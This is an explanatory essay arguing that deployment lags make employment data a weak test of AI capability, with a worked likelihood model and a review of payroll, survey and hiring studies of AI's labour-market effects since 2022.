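# Why deployment lags make employment data a weak test of AI capability claims

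## What jobs figures are asked to prove about AI

People often cite employment statistics in arguments about how capable artificial intelligence (AI) is. They reason that if AI systems can do the work that employers pay people to do, employers will need fewer people, and unemployment rates, payroll counts or the size of particular occupations will change. Some commentators conclude from steady employment that AI is overrated, while others conclude from shrinking occupations that it is already replacing workers. Both conclusions depend on how quickly employers put new AI abilities to use. If this takes years, the same figures can fit very different claims about what AI can do.

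By late 2026 AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, yet US unemployment in November 2026 was only 4.0 percent. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that the unemployment rate fell anyway. The rate covers only people who have a job or are looking for one, and that group shrank by about 178,000. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, a research firm, called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job already have one, while other analysts were alarmed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Welcome to the new zero’*, reported that the number of new jobs needed to hold unemployment steady may now be close to zero. If so, a small monthly loss does not indicate a slump.

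Writers on AI are just as divided. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh*, argues that there is no evidence so far that generative AI is replacing knowledge workers on a large scale, or that it can. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, also starts from a healthy labour market, but suggests that AI may be creating new work for people while it takes over old tasks. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) looks at 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had flagged as exposed to AI. Employment in them fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent.

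### From capability to job counts

Capability means what an AI system can do when someone gives it the work and the access it needs. Several steps come between a capability and its effect on employment statistics. A developer has to turn the capability into a product, and a firm has to adopt it, which means only that the firm uses AI at all. The firm's staff then have to hand over a good part of the work that AI could do. The share they hand over is the depth of use, and it can stay small for years after a firm adopts AI. The firm then has to reorganise its work around the new tool before it has much reason to change whom it hires, what it pays and how many people it employs. The deployment lag is the time between AI being able to do a kind of work and AI doing that work widely in the economy.

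A forecaster can be right about what AI will be able to do and still be wrong about jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference ten years ago that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. AI is now well established in medical imaging, and the US regulator has cleared more than 500 products, but radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against the patient's history, judge how urgent they are, discuss the results with other people and sign the reports.

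Customer support looks like an easier case for automation because much of the work is conversation, which language models do well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* lists handling complaints, processing orders and answering questions among the occupation's duties, and about 3 million jobs in 2022. Even so, the effect on employment can stall or disappear at every step of deployment.

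The first obstacle is turning a model into a working product. A model that can write a good reply to a complaint still needs access to the company's order records, and somebody has to decide whether it may issue a refund. CX Dive, a trade publication, quoted a warning that organisations will have to pay to modernise their infrastructure or fail to get a positive return. The kind of product also matters, because an assistant that drafts answers for a human agent makes the agent faster but leaves a person on every call.

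The company then has to adopt the AI. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, the most cautious estimate is that about 20 percent of US firms use AI. Gartner (2026), a research and consulting firm, found that 80 percent of 321 customer service leaders were under pressure to change their workforce because of AI. But they have a reason to hesitate, because only 4 percent of customer service organisations had achieved the return they expected from AI, as Gibson reported in *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (2026).

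A company that has adopted AI may still give it only the simplest enquiries, partly because customers want to be able to reach a human agent. In a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers, 87 percent called that option essential (Davison, 2026, *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human*). The payments company Klarna went "all in" on AI in 2024, according to CX Dive, and partly reversed course a year later so that customers would always have that option. Limited use is also common outside customer support. Gartner found that only 22 percent of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or taken what it calls an AI-first approach.

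Even if the AI takes over a large share of the enquiries, the company may use the freed hours for other work instead of cutting staff. In an October 2025 survey by Gartner (2025), 55 percent of service leaders reported stable staffing while their teams handled more customers. In a later Gartner survey of 275 leaders, reported in Gibson's *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (2026), 71 percent were moving agents into different roles within customer service. More than half had also hired specialists to support their AI projects, so the reorganisation created some jobs.

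Companies that want fewer agents tend to reduce their numbers gradually. Gartner found that 63 percent of service leaders were shrinking their frontline staff by not replacing people who leave. A support centre that loses a fifth of its agents each year and replaces none of them halves its staff in about three years without announcing a layoff. In the newer survey, 45 percent of leaders reported a hiring freeze, but only 21 percent said their organisation had cut agents because of AI. Those organisations had cut their workforce by an average of 16.7 percent over 18 months. If all the organisations in the survey were the same size, this would come to about 3.5 percent of agents, before any rehiring. According to Gibson, 7 percent of leaders said their organisations had already rehired people, and another 11 percent said theirs planned to.

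Even a real loss of support jobs may not show up in national figures. Smith draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who separate three effects of automation. Machines displace workers from some tasks, higher productivity raises demand for labour in the remaining tasks, and new technology creates new tasks. Total employment can rise or fall depending on which effect is largest, so a capable technology need not reduce it. Some of the offsetting jobs come from building the technology. In the November report, Rainey linked a gain of 13,000 manufacturing jobs to massive investment in AI. The unemployment rate is a particularly poor measure of job losses from AI because a former support agent who finds work in a clinic, or who stops looking for work, is not counted as unemployed.

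AI can also raise employment in one occupation and lower it in another that looks equally open to AI. An occupation's exposure is researchers' estimate of how much of its work AI could do or speed up. According to TechInformed, the Bureau of Labor Statistics rates both customer service representatives and web developers as very highly exposed, yet projects that by 2035 employment will fall by 5 percent in customer service and grow by nearly 4 percent in web development.

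### Three forecasts

Much of the argument about AI and work is between three forecasts that differ on how fast AI capability will grow and how fast the economy will adopt it.

Under the fast forecast, AI will soon be able to do most office work and will spread through the economy within a few years. Its best-known proponent is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who has warned that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear.

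In the slow-adoption forecast, capability rises quickly but organisations take many years to use it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor have argued for such long delays under the name "AI as normal technology". SIEPR presents the history of earlier inventions, which transformed work gradually, as the strongest argument for this view.

Under the slow-capability forecast, firms make little use of AI because it still lacks abilities that jobs require. Scherer, who doubts that AI can replace knowledge workers at scale, comes close to this view. Gartner analyst Emily Potosky applies it only to customer support, saying in MHL News' *Companies That Cut Customer Service Staff Due to AI Will Rehire* that AI "simply isn't mature enough" to replace human agents fully.

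Under both the slow-adoption and slow-capability forecasts, most firms will use AI lightly over the next few years, occupations will change size slowly, and unemployment will depend mainly on other things. But if the slow-adoption forecast is right, highly capable AI already exists or soon will, and anyone able to move faster than the average firm, including a start-up, a government or a criminal, can use it as soon as it exists. If the slow-capability forecast is right, they will have much less to use. This difference doesn't matter for predicting next year's labour market, but it may be the main question for someone judging the risks or value of AI.

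Klarna's partial retreat from AI customer support could have happened because the AI could not handle difficult cases, or because customers wanted a person even though the AI handled those cases adequately. Klarna would employ the same number of agents either way, so distinguishing between these explanations would require examining the enquiries themselves to see how well the AI dealt with them.

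### What makes a test weak

A test is weak when its result is likely whichever hypothesis is true. Someone who sows seeds and inspects the soil the next morning will find it bare whether the seeds are dead or alive. The observation is accurate, but it gives no reason to change one's mind about the seeds. Bare soil three weeks later would be strong evidence that they are dead, because living seeds would probably have sprouted by then.

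The low unemployment rate in 2026 does little to support the claim that AI is overrated. Employment should be steady if AI lacks the abilities that jobs require, but it should also be roughly steady if AI has many of those abilities and firms are still running pilots, freezing some vacancies and moving staff around. Even the forecast of fast adoption allows for ordinary figures until the rapid uptake begins. An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls findings from current labour data "weak signals" about the future, because any lasting effect of today's language models would probably take years to show up.

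The same standard applies to job losses cited as proof of capability. Employment of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald. A fall would be expected if AI can do support work, but it was also likely without modern AI. MyFuture's careers page *Customer Service Representatives* includes a projection for 2019 to 2029 that already had the occupation shrinking by 2 percent as more of its tasks became automated. In *Occupational projections overview, 2021–31*, DeZarn, Ilic-Godfrey and Krutsch (2023) projected a 4.5 percent decline for office and administrative support as a whole, partly because of changes in technology, including ordinary software.

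The actual fall was much steeper than projected, which suggests that something besides the old trend contributed. AI may be one cause, but Kathy Ross of Gartner (2026) attributed most recent staff cuts partly to broader economic conditions. Company statements don't settle whether AI was responsible, because executives have a motive to credit it. Brookings points out that a chief executive can announce an AI-driven layoff with more pride than one that corrects for over-hiring after the pandemic.

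Job losses can even result from overestimating AI. Ross describes companies that cut staff because of what they expect AI to do, find that it cannot handle the volume or complexity of the work, and then have to rehire. In the months before they rehire, employment records show a real loss of jobs, and AI is the reason for it, even though the AI could not do the work. The records for those months would look much the same if the AI had succeeded.

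Some employment figures would be strong evidence of AI's abilities. If unemployment stayed at 15 percent for years, concentrated among office workers whose former employers had handed their work to AI and kept up output, it would be very hard to explain unless AI had the abilities those jobs require. But a fall of a few percent in employment in an already declining occupation has several easy explanations, and so does a national unemployment rate that has hardly moved.

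## How a delay hides the difference between forecasts: a worked model

A short calculation shows how much slow uptake weakens employment figures as a test of AI. It treats AI's effect on the number of jobs as the product of four factors:

job effect = exposed share of employment × share of that work AI can do × depth of use × share of saved labour that becomes fewer jobs

The numbers in this example are round figures chosen to make the logic easy to follow, not estimates for the real economy.

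### The four factors

The exposed share is the share of total employment in work that AI might plausibly take over, which today is mostly work at a computer. The example sets it at 0.4. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly estimated that 40 percent of labour income is potentially exposed to automation by generative AI. That is almost twice Daron Acemoglu's estimate, so even this factor is uncertain.

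The model measures capability as the share of exposed work that AI can do. It averages depth of use over the whole economy, so a firm that doesn't use AI counts as zero.

The last factor is needed because employers may not cut an hour of employment for every hour of work AI saves. If AI saves a team the work of two people and the employer drops one post, the factor is 0.5, the value in the example. It would be much lower for the customer service departments that moved agents into other roles. The factor may also change as AI spreads. In a 2026 study of AI and the labour market, Anthropic cites work by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb on jobs in which every task has to go well for the result to be worth anything. In such jobs, employment might not change until AI has reached all the tasks.

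Economists often multiply factors in this way. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the gain in productivity by multiplying the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. The method is transparent, but an error in one factor changes the result by the same proportion. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but replaces an average productivity effect of 27 percent with a projected 175.1 percent. Multiplying 0.199 (the share of tasks), 1.751 (the productivity effect) and 0.57 (labour's share of costs) gives a gain of about 19.9 percent over ten years. With an effect of 27 percent, the gain would be about 3.1 percent.

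### What the three forecasts predict

Suppose a statistician has accounted for every other influence on employment and can estimate AI's effect with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, meaning that the estimate typically misses the true value by about that much through chance. All three forecasts use an exposed share of 0.4 and a last factor of 0.5, so they differ only in capability and depth of use.

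Under the fast forecast, AI can do half of the exposed work and people hand over 30 percent of that half. The predicted job loss is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3.0 percent of all jobs. Under the slow-adoption forecast, AI is just as capable, but depth of use is only 3 percent, so the loss is 0.3 percent. Under the slow-capability forecast, AI can do only a tenth of the exposed work and depth of use is again 3 percent, so the loss is 0.06 percent. In an economy with 100 million jobs, the losses would be 3 million, 300,000 and 60,000 jobs.

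Suppose the statistician's estimate is zero. If errors follow a normal distribution, the likelihood of an estimate that lies z standard errors from the true value is proportional to exp(−z²/2). The last column of the table gives this quantity for each forecast. A value of 1 means the forecast matched the estimate exactly.

| Forecast | Share of exposed work AI can do | Depth of use | Predicted job loss | Distance from zero, in standard errors | Relative likelihood of an estimate of zero |
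|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.5 | 30% | 3.0% | 10 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| Slow-adoption | 0.5 | 3% | 0.3% | 1 | 0.61 |
| Slow-capability | 0.1 | 3% | 0.06% | 0.2 | 0.98 |

An estimate of zero all but rules out the fast forecast, in which AI is already doing 30 percent of the work it can do. But the likelihood ratio of the slow-adoption forecast to the slow-capability forecast is 0.61 divided by 0.98, or about 0.62. Someone who thought the two equally probable beforehand should now put them at 38 and 62 percent. That is a small shift, given that AI is five times as capable under one forecast as under the other.

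Even if the estimate came out at exactly 0.3 percent, as the slow-adoption forecast predicts, it would favour that forecast by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4, which would move even odds to 58 to 42. The ratio is small because the predictions are only 0.24 points apart, less than one standard error. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 points would separate them well, but this would take about 36 times as much data, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size.

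Real studies are often less precise than the example. Anthropic compared unemployment among the quarter of workers whose jobs were most exposed to AI with unemployment among workers whose jobs had no measured exposure. It estimated that it could detect only differences of about 1 percentage point or more, which implies a standard error of roughly half a point. Looking only at exposed work makes the effects easier to see, but not by enough. If all the losses in the example fell on the exposed 40 percent of employment, the slow-adoption forecast would imply a loss of 0.75 percent there, and the slow-capability forecast a loss of 0.15 percent. That difference of 0.6 points is too small for Anthropic's method to detect reliably, even if everyone who lost a job became unemployed.

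The test becomes strong when depth of use rises. At a depth of 20 percent, with capability unchanged, the slow-adoption forecast predicts a loss of 2.0 percent and the slow-capability forecast a loss of 0.4 percent. The predictions are 1.6 points apart, which is more than five standard errors. An estimate equal to either prediction would favour that forecast by more than a million to one. The employment series and its standard error are the same as before, when they were barely enough to distinguish the forecasts.

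In this example, the gap between the two predictions grows by 0.08 points with each additional percentage point of depth. At a depth of about 11 percent, the predictions are three standard errors apart, and an estimate that matches one of them favours it over the other by about 90 to 1. So how well employment data tests capability depends mainly on how much of its potential work AI is already doing.

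### Capability and depth enter as a product

The calculation assumed that the statistician knew the depth of use. Without that knowledge, even perfect employment data couldn't show what AI can do, because only the product of capability and depth affects the number of jobs. Employment falls by 0.3 percent if AI can do half of the exposed work and people hand over 3 percent of that half. It falls by the same amount if AI can do 15 percent of the exposed work and people hand over 10 percent of that, or if AI can do 5 percent and people hand over 30 percent of that. AI is ten times as capable in the first case as in the third.

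The strong test at a depth of 20 percent has the same weakness. A loss of 0.4 percent matches the slow-capability forecast at that depth, but it also matches the slow-adoption forecast at a depth of 4 percent. The result is decisive only if someone has measured depth separately, through surveys or usage records. Such measurements are hard to link to jobs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), data on adoption by occupation are scarce, especially outside the United States, and most studies of employment rely on exposure instead.

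A more detailed model doesn't remove the difficulty. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models the change in an occupation's employment as a product of three terms, based on how much of the occupation's work consists of carrying out tasks, how strongly its employment responds to AI capability, and how much capability has grown. The paper fits a simplified version to employment data but warns that this does not identify the effect of AI. Employment in an occupation also reflects how much customers buy, how many workers are available and how the job has changed.

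Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, prove a similar result for a widely quoted index of AI hiring. The index, published by OECD.AI, compares the growth of AI-skilled hiring with the growth of all hiring. Researchers can look for displacement by testing whether employment grows more slowly where the index is higher. But the resulting estimate is the sum of three unknowns: any real displacement, AI hiring's distinct response to the business cycle, and shocks that hit AI hiring and employment together. The estimate can therefore be negative when AI displaces nobody, or zero when it displaces many people. Collecting more observations of the same kind doesn't help separate the three.

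In the same paper, Bertamini and colleagues give a reason to distrust small standard errors. They compared the index with employment in 24 European countries and found that two or three of them supplied most of the information. Their standard error was about 0.24 points, smaller than the one in the worked example. But because the result depended on so few countries, the smallest effect they could reliably have detected was about 2.1 points, more than four times the effect they estimated. A finding of no effect from such data would be very weak evidence against an effect.

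### An unknown lag

The fast forecast looked badly wrong in the worked example because it was tied to a date, with depth of use predicted to be 30 percent by now. Few forecasters are that precise, and one who expects rapid uptake may be unsure whether it has begun.

Suppose this forecaster thinks depth is equally likely to have reached 30 percent already or to be still at 3 percent. An estimate of zero is practically impossible in the first case but has a relative likelihood of 0.61 in the second, for an average of about 0.30. The slow-capability forecast has a relative likelihood of 0.98, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.31, and someone who started with even odds would lower the probability of the fast forecast only from 50 to 24 percent. The estimate is now moderate evidence against the fast forecast, where before it had nearly ruled it out.

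If a forecaster can always postpone the start of rapid uptake by another year, no employment figure can contradict the forecast, and so none can support it. Employment figures become stronger evidence if forecasters state in advance how deeply they expect AI to be used, and when.

### Data about earlier models

Employment data take time to collect and analyse, and AI improves in the meantime. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used US unemployment records that ended in October 2025 and job histories that ended in December 2024. In the October 2026 version, they note that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, that length would have grown about 16-fold in the year between the last unemployment records and that version of the paper.

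The gap between the data and current AI is wider than these dates suggest. A firm that changed its staffing in October 2025 was probably responding to tools it had bought and tested months earlier, and those tools were built on even older models. The employment figures for that month therefore reflect the effects of AI systems at least one generation behind the newest, and often more. Brookings concludes that even robust findings about the current generation of language models could quickly become obsolete.

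Older data can be almost useless for testing claims about AI. In *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, Chen and Meng (2026) matched wage data for 635 US occupations from 2019 and 2023 with a measure of AI exposure. They ran the comparison to show why it could not test their theory about wages. Generative AI had been in use for only a few months of that period, and the exposure measure recorded what AI might affect rather than where people were using it.

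Exposure scores also go out of date. Anthropic points out that a widely used set of ratings reflects what language models could do in early 2023. A study that combines these ratings with 2025 employment data tests whether employment has changed in jobs exposed to the AI of early 2023, so its results are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026.

### Extra demand can cancel the job losses

The last factor in the formula, the share of saved labour that turns into job losses, was 0.5 throughout the example. If it were zero, all three forecasts would predict no job losses, however capable AI was and however deeply people used it.

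This can happen because cheaper production usually lowers prices, which leads people to buy more. Suppose AI lets each worker in an industry produce 10 percent more. If customers buy only 5 percent more when the price falls, the industry needs about 4.5 percent fewer workers. If they buy 10 percent more, it needs the same number, and if they buy 20 percent more, it needs about 9 percent more workers. Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of demand.

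In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) studied two centuries of data on the US textile, steel and car industries. Automation at first increased employment in these industries because demand grew faster than productivity. Once people had about as much cloth, steel and transport as they wanted, further productivity gains reduced the number of jobs. For decades, then, the number of textile workers was a misleading measure of the power of textile machinery.

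Something similar may be happening in software. SIEPR cites an analysis of online job advertisements in which postings for software developers grew faster over the past year than those for other occupations, although developers are among the workers most exposed to AI. It also cites a study of firms that bought AI for business use. Their employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after adoption, mainly at the firms that spent the most on AI per employee. This doesn't prove that AI created the jobs, because growing firms may be more willing to buy new tools. But the formula does allow for job growth. If the last factor were −0.2 instead of 0.5, the fast forecast's capability and depth would imply a 1.2 percent increase in jobs.

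Employment can stay steady even when AI is very capable and widely used, if demand keeps absorbing the saved labour. Deeper use would not make employment data a stronger test in that case, so this problem is separate from the delay. Data on output per worker would help, because an industry in which AI does much of the work should produce more per worker even if it employs just as many people.

### Other causes of job losses

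So far, the statistician could remove every other influence on employment. Real researchers can't, and this weakens findings of job losses as much as findings of no losses. The problem is particularly bad for AI because several other shocks hit the same office occupations at about the same time.

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. Technology companies were also correcting for heavy hiring during the pandemic, and Frank and colleagues note that job postings for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell steeply. They also mention a tax change that, from 2022, made US firms spread deductions for domestic research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of taking them at once. They offer the tax change only as a hypothesis, since they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its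 effect on employment. Brookings adds tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers, which also differ between occupations.

The estimated effect of ChatGPT's release on unemployment can depend on how researchers account for interest rates. When Frank and colleagues left interest rates out, unemployment risk in exposed occupations appeared to rise strongly after the release. Once they allowed exposed occupations to respond to interest rates differently than other occupations, the additional effect after the release was no longer statistically significant.

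The effects of remote work are especially hard to separate from those of AI, because AI can often help with jobs that people can do on a computer at home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the two kinds of exposure across occupations, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The paper also explains that remote work might hurt young workers in particular because junior staff are harder to supervise from a distance and learn more slowly, which gives employers less reason to hire them. In data from four countries, each kind of exposure on its own predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the researchers included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero. Fortune (2026) reported other research that traced the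 whole rise in relative youth unemployment to fields where remote work is possible.

By contrast, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations is about 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap remains when they account for interest rates and remote work, or leave out technology firms, but it shrinks when they account for education. They do not present it as a causal estimate. Their earlier note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), found that the most exposed occupations tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than others, but it also concluded that factors other than AI probably explain at least part of the decline before 2024.

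In the worked example, suppose that confounders (other causes that the statistician cannot fully remove) typically shift the estimate by about 1 percentage point in either direction. Combining this with the original standard error of 0.3 points gives a total uncertainty of about 1.04 points. At a depth of 20 percent, the slow-adoption and slow-capability forecasts are still 1.6 points apart, but this is only about one and a half times the uncertainty. An estimate that exactly matches one forecast favours it by about 3 to 1, compared with more than a million to one without confounders. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would contain the same confounders.

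### Whether the lag depends on capability

The model's most questionable assumption is that the lag does not depend on capability. The slow-adoption and slow-capability forecasts both used a depth of 3 percent, even though AI can do five times as much in the slow-adoption forecast. People might well use AI more if it were better, and then low use would itself be evidence of low capability.

Even a modest link between capability and adoption changes the result. Suppose AI that can do half of the exposed work would by now have reached a depth of 6 percent instead of 3 percent. The slow-adoption forecast would then predict a job loss of 0.6 percent, two standard errors from zero. An estimate of zero would move even odds on that forecast to about 12 to 88, instead of 38 to 62. At a depth of 15 percent, the same estimate would all but rule out the forecast.

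Some economic models treat capability and uptake separately. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a model of rapid automation, has separate parameters for the growth of capability and the speed of diffusion, because firms have to integrate AI with their systems, check its quality, settle who is liable for mistakes and reorganise their work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which measured how well AI performs tasks from the labour market, warns that the costs of putting AI to work may be substantial, especially for smaller firms. Frank and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans to match.

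Full independence between depth and capability is still hard to believe, since a firm that could replace costly work immediately would have a strong reason to do so. Better AI reduces some obstacles. A model that rarely makes mistakes needs less checking, and one that can operate ordinary office software needs less integration. But better AI does little to settle legal liability or give a firm permission to share its customers' records. If depth rises somewhat with capability, steady employment is stronger evidence against highly capable AI than the ratio of 0.62 suggests. How much stronger depends on which of these obstacles is holding firms back.

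## What employment records since 2022 show

Economists have looked for AI's effect on jobs in payroll records, household surveys, government registers and job advertisements. Some find a large fall in the employment of young workers, while others find no change. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies cover different people and periods. Several studies also could not have detected an effect as small as the one in the slow-adoption forecast.

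A study's standard error gives a rough idea of how large an effect it could have missed. By convention, a study can reliably detect an effect if it has an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant result, which requires a true effect about 2.8 times the standard error. The detectable effects below are 2.8 times the published standard errors, except where a paper reports its own figure.

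### Payroll records

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's clients, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed group, so the researchers see no widespread displacement.

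Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 0.89 times its old level, instead of the 1.10 it would have reached by growing as fast as in the other groups, which accounts for the 19 percent shortfall. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

A gap of this size hardly changes total employment, because it affects a small group of workers. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which tracks similar ADP data, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in November 2022. A little over half of them worked in the two most exposed occupation groups. Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would amount to slightly less than 1 percent of all jobs in the sample. The comparison may also overstate the loss, because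 a young person who takes a job in a care home instead of a call centre is counted twice, lowering employment in one occupation group and raising it in the other.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. For the youngest workers, employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth, with a standard error of 3.6 points. This test could easily have missed a true gap of less than about 10 points. The standard errors for workers over 35 are about 3 points, so the finding of no gap among experienced workers does not rule out a gap of several points. For those aged 50 and over, the estimate is −0.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −7 to +5.

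The best reason to suspect AI is that young workers lost ground in occupations where people hand tasks over to it. Usage records for the AI model Claude show whether people hand a task over or work through it with Claude. Employment growth for the youngest workers was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's hand-over use, and the relationship was weaker for older workers. Collaborative use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment. Higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. Employment of the most exposed young workers also fell most, by about 19 percent, in the states that use Claude most.

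The researchers give several reasons for caution. When they account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap halves to 9 points, with a standard error of 5.3. In the sample of firms that starts in 2021 instead of 2018, it falls to 6 points and is not statistically significant. The smaller estimates are better if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt the job market for graduates. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that people learn through formal education, accounting for education removes part of AI's effect. These two possibilities are hard to separate with the available data because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of the workforce in any of the least exposed occupations.

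The ADP data also show that employment in exposed jobs was changing before ChatGPT, as Frank and colleagues found in other records. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic rise by late 2022. A return to normal doesn't explain the remaining 17 points. But when the researchers account for interest rates, education and remote work together, the decline since November 2022 shrinks to about 8 points and is not statistically significant.

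The estimates that compare workers within the same firm are less stable. Earlier versions of the study led with these, reporting a relative decline of 13 percent in data up to July 2025 and 16 percent two months later. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations, they found that the within-firm estimates still pointed towards a decline but were more sensitive to the choice of method. They now lead with the simple comparison, which needs no statistical model. With that comparison, though, a bad year at firms with many young office workers can look like an effect of AI.

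Most of the gap also predates the newest AI. In the simple comparison, it had already reached 15 percent in July 2025, so only 4 of the 19 points were added over the following year. If AI caused the gap, chatbots caused most of it, before agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using other software) came into wide use.

### Hiring falls before layoffs rise

The gap for young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them. A wave of dismissals would have raised the rate at which young people left or lost their jobs, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that this rate has fallen since 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

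Employers have good reasons to cut hiring before laying anyone off. A firm owes no severance on a vacancy it leaves open, and it can fill the position later if the AI doesn't work well enough. Cutting hiring first protects current employees at the expense of people looking for their first job.

A fall in hiring can also show up in hiring data years before it shows up in the number of people employed. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers, a fifth of whom leave each year, and employers normally hire 20 replacements. If hiring drops by 14 percent, employers hire about 17 people instead of 20, and employment is only about 3 percent lower after a year. If hiring stays at that level and a fifth of workers still leave each year, employment will eventually be 14 percent lower, but it will take more than a decade to get close.

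Anthropic researchers got the 14 percent figure from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. Entry into unexposed occupations held steady at about 2 percent a month, while entry into the most exposed ones fell by about half a percentage point. On average since ChatGPT's release, the rate in exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022. There was no such fall for people over 25. But the result is only just statistically significant, which implies a standard error of about 7 points, so the test could reliably detect only a fall of about 20 percent or more. Survey respondents also make mistakes when they report job changes.

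In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) combined the Current Population Survey with a government survey of job openings and turnover. They found that since the arrival of language models, job finding and job switching have fallen more among workers with high AI exposure and adoption than among others. These workers have also become more likely to change what they do within the same job. An exception is California, where Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees.

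Weak hiring may have causes other than AI. Hiring and separations have both fallen across the US labour market, and a general freeze hurts new entrants most. Exposed occupations recruit more graduates, who start work at 22 or later, so a freeze could hit this age group harder in exposed jobs than in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. The freeze therefore can't explain the whole gap, though it may explain part of it.

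### Household surveys

Researchers who look at unemployment instead of payrolls have mostly found nothing unusual. Anthropic's comparison found that the gap in unemployment between the most exposed workers and the unexposed has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. This is quite a strong test for a severe shock. US unemployment doubled in the 2007–2009 recession, and a similar doubling among the most exposed workers would take their rate from 3 to 6 percent, an increase three times the smallest change the method can detect. The comparison is a poor test for milder effects, however. The most exposed quarter of the workforce is about 40 million people, so the method could miss a rise of just under 1 point that put almost 400,000 of them out of work. The estimate also averages every month since late 2022, so the months of 2023, when chatbots were weaker, count as much as later ones.

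Recent graduates should be among the first to suffer if firms stop hiring. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. They focused on June, July and August 2026 because unemployment in this group is nearly 2 percentage points higher in summer, when new graduates look for work. They also thought 2026 might be the first year when AI use was wide enough to matter. They compared that summer with the previous four years, and recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They found no significant rise in unemployment in any of these comparisons.

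Fairlie and Wu also repeated the analysis counting "sidelined" graduates, who want a job but have not searched for one in the past four weeks. Including them added nearly 2 points to the unemployment rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. When they compared occupations, they found some evidence of a link between unemployment and the availability of remote work.

By a rough calculation, one summer of the survey would reliably reveal a rise in unemployment among recent graduates only if the rise were about 2 percentage points or more. This assumes that three summer months provide the equivalent of 2,000 independent responses from recent graduates in the labour force and that 8 percent of them are unemployed, which gives a standard error of about 0.6 points. It also assumes a comparison with four earlier summers of the same size. Comparisons with other groups would need a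 larger rise. SIEPR put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. A rise of that size would be serious for the graduates but hard to detect in a single summer.

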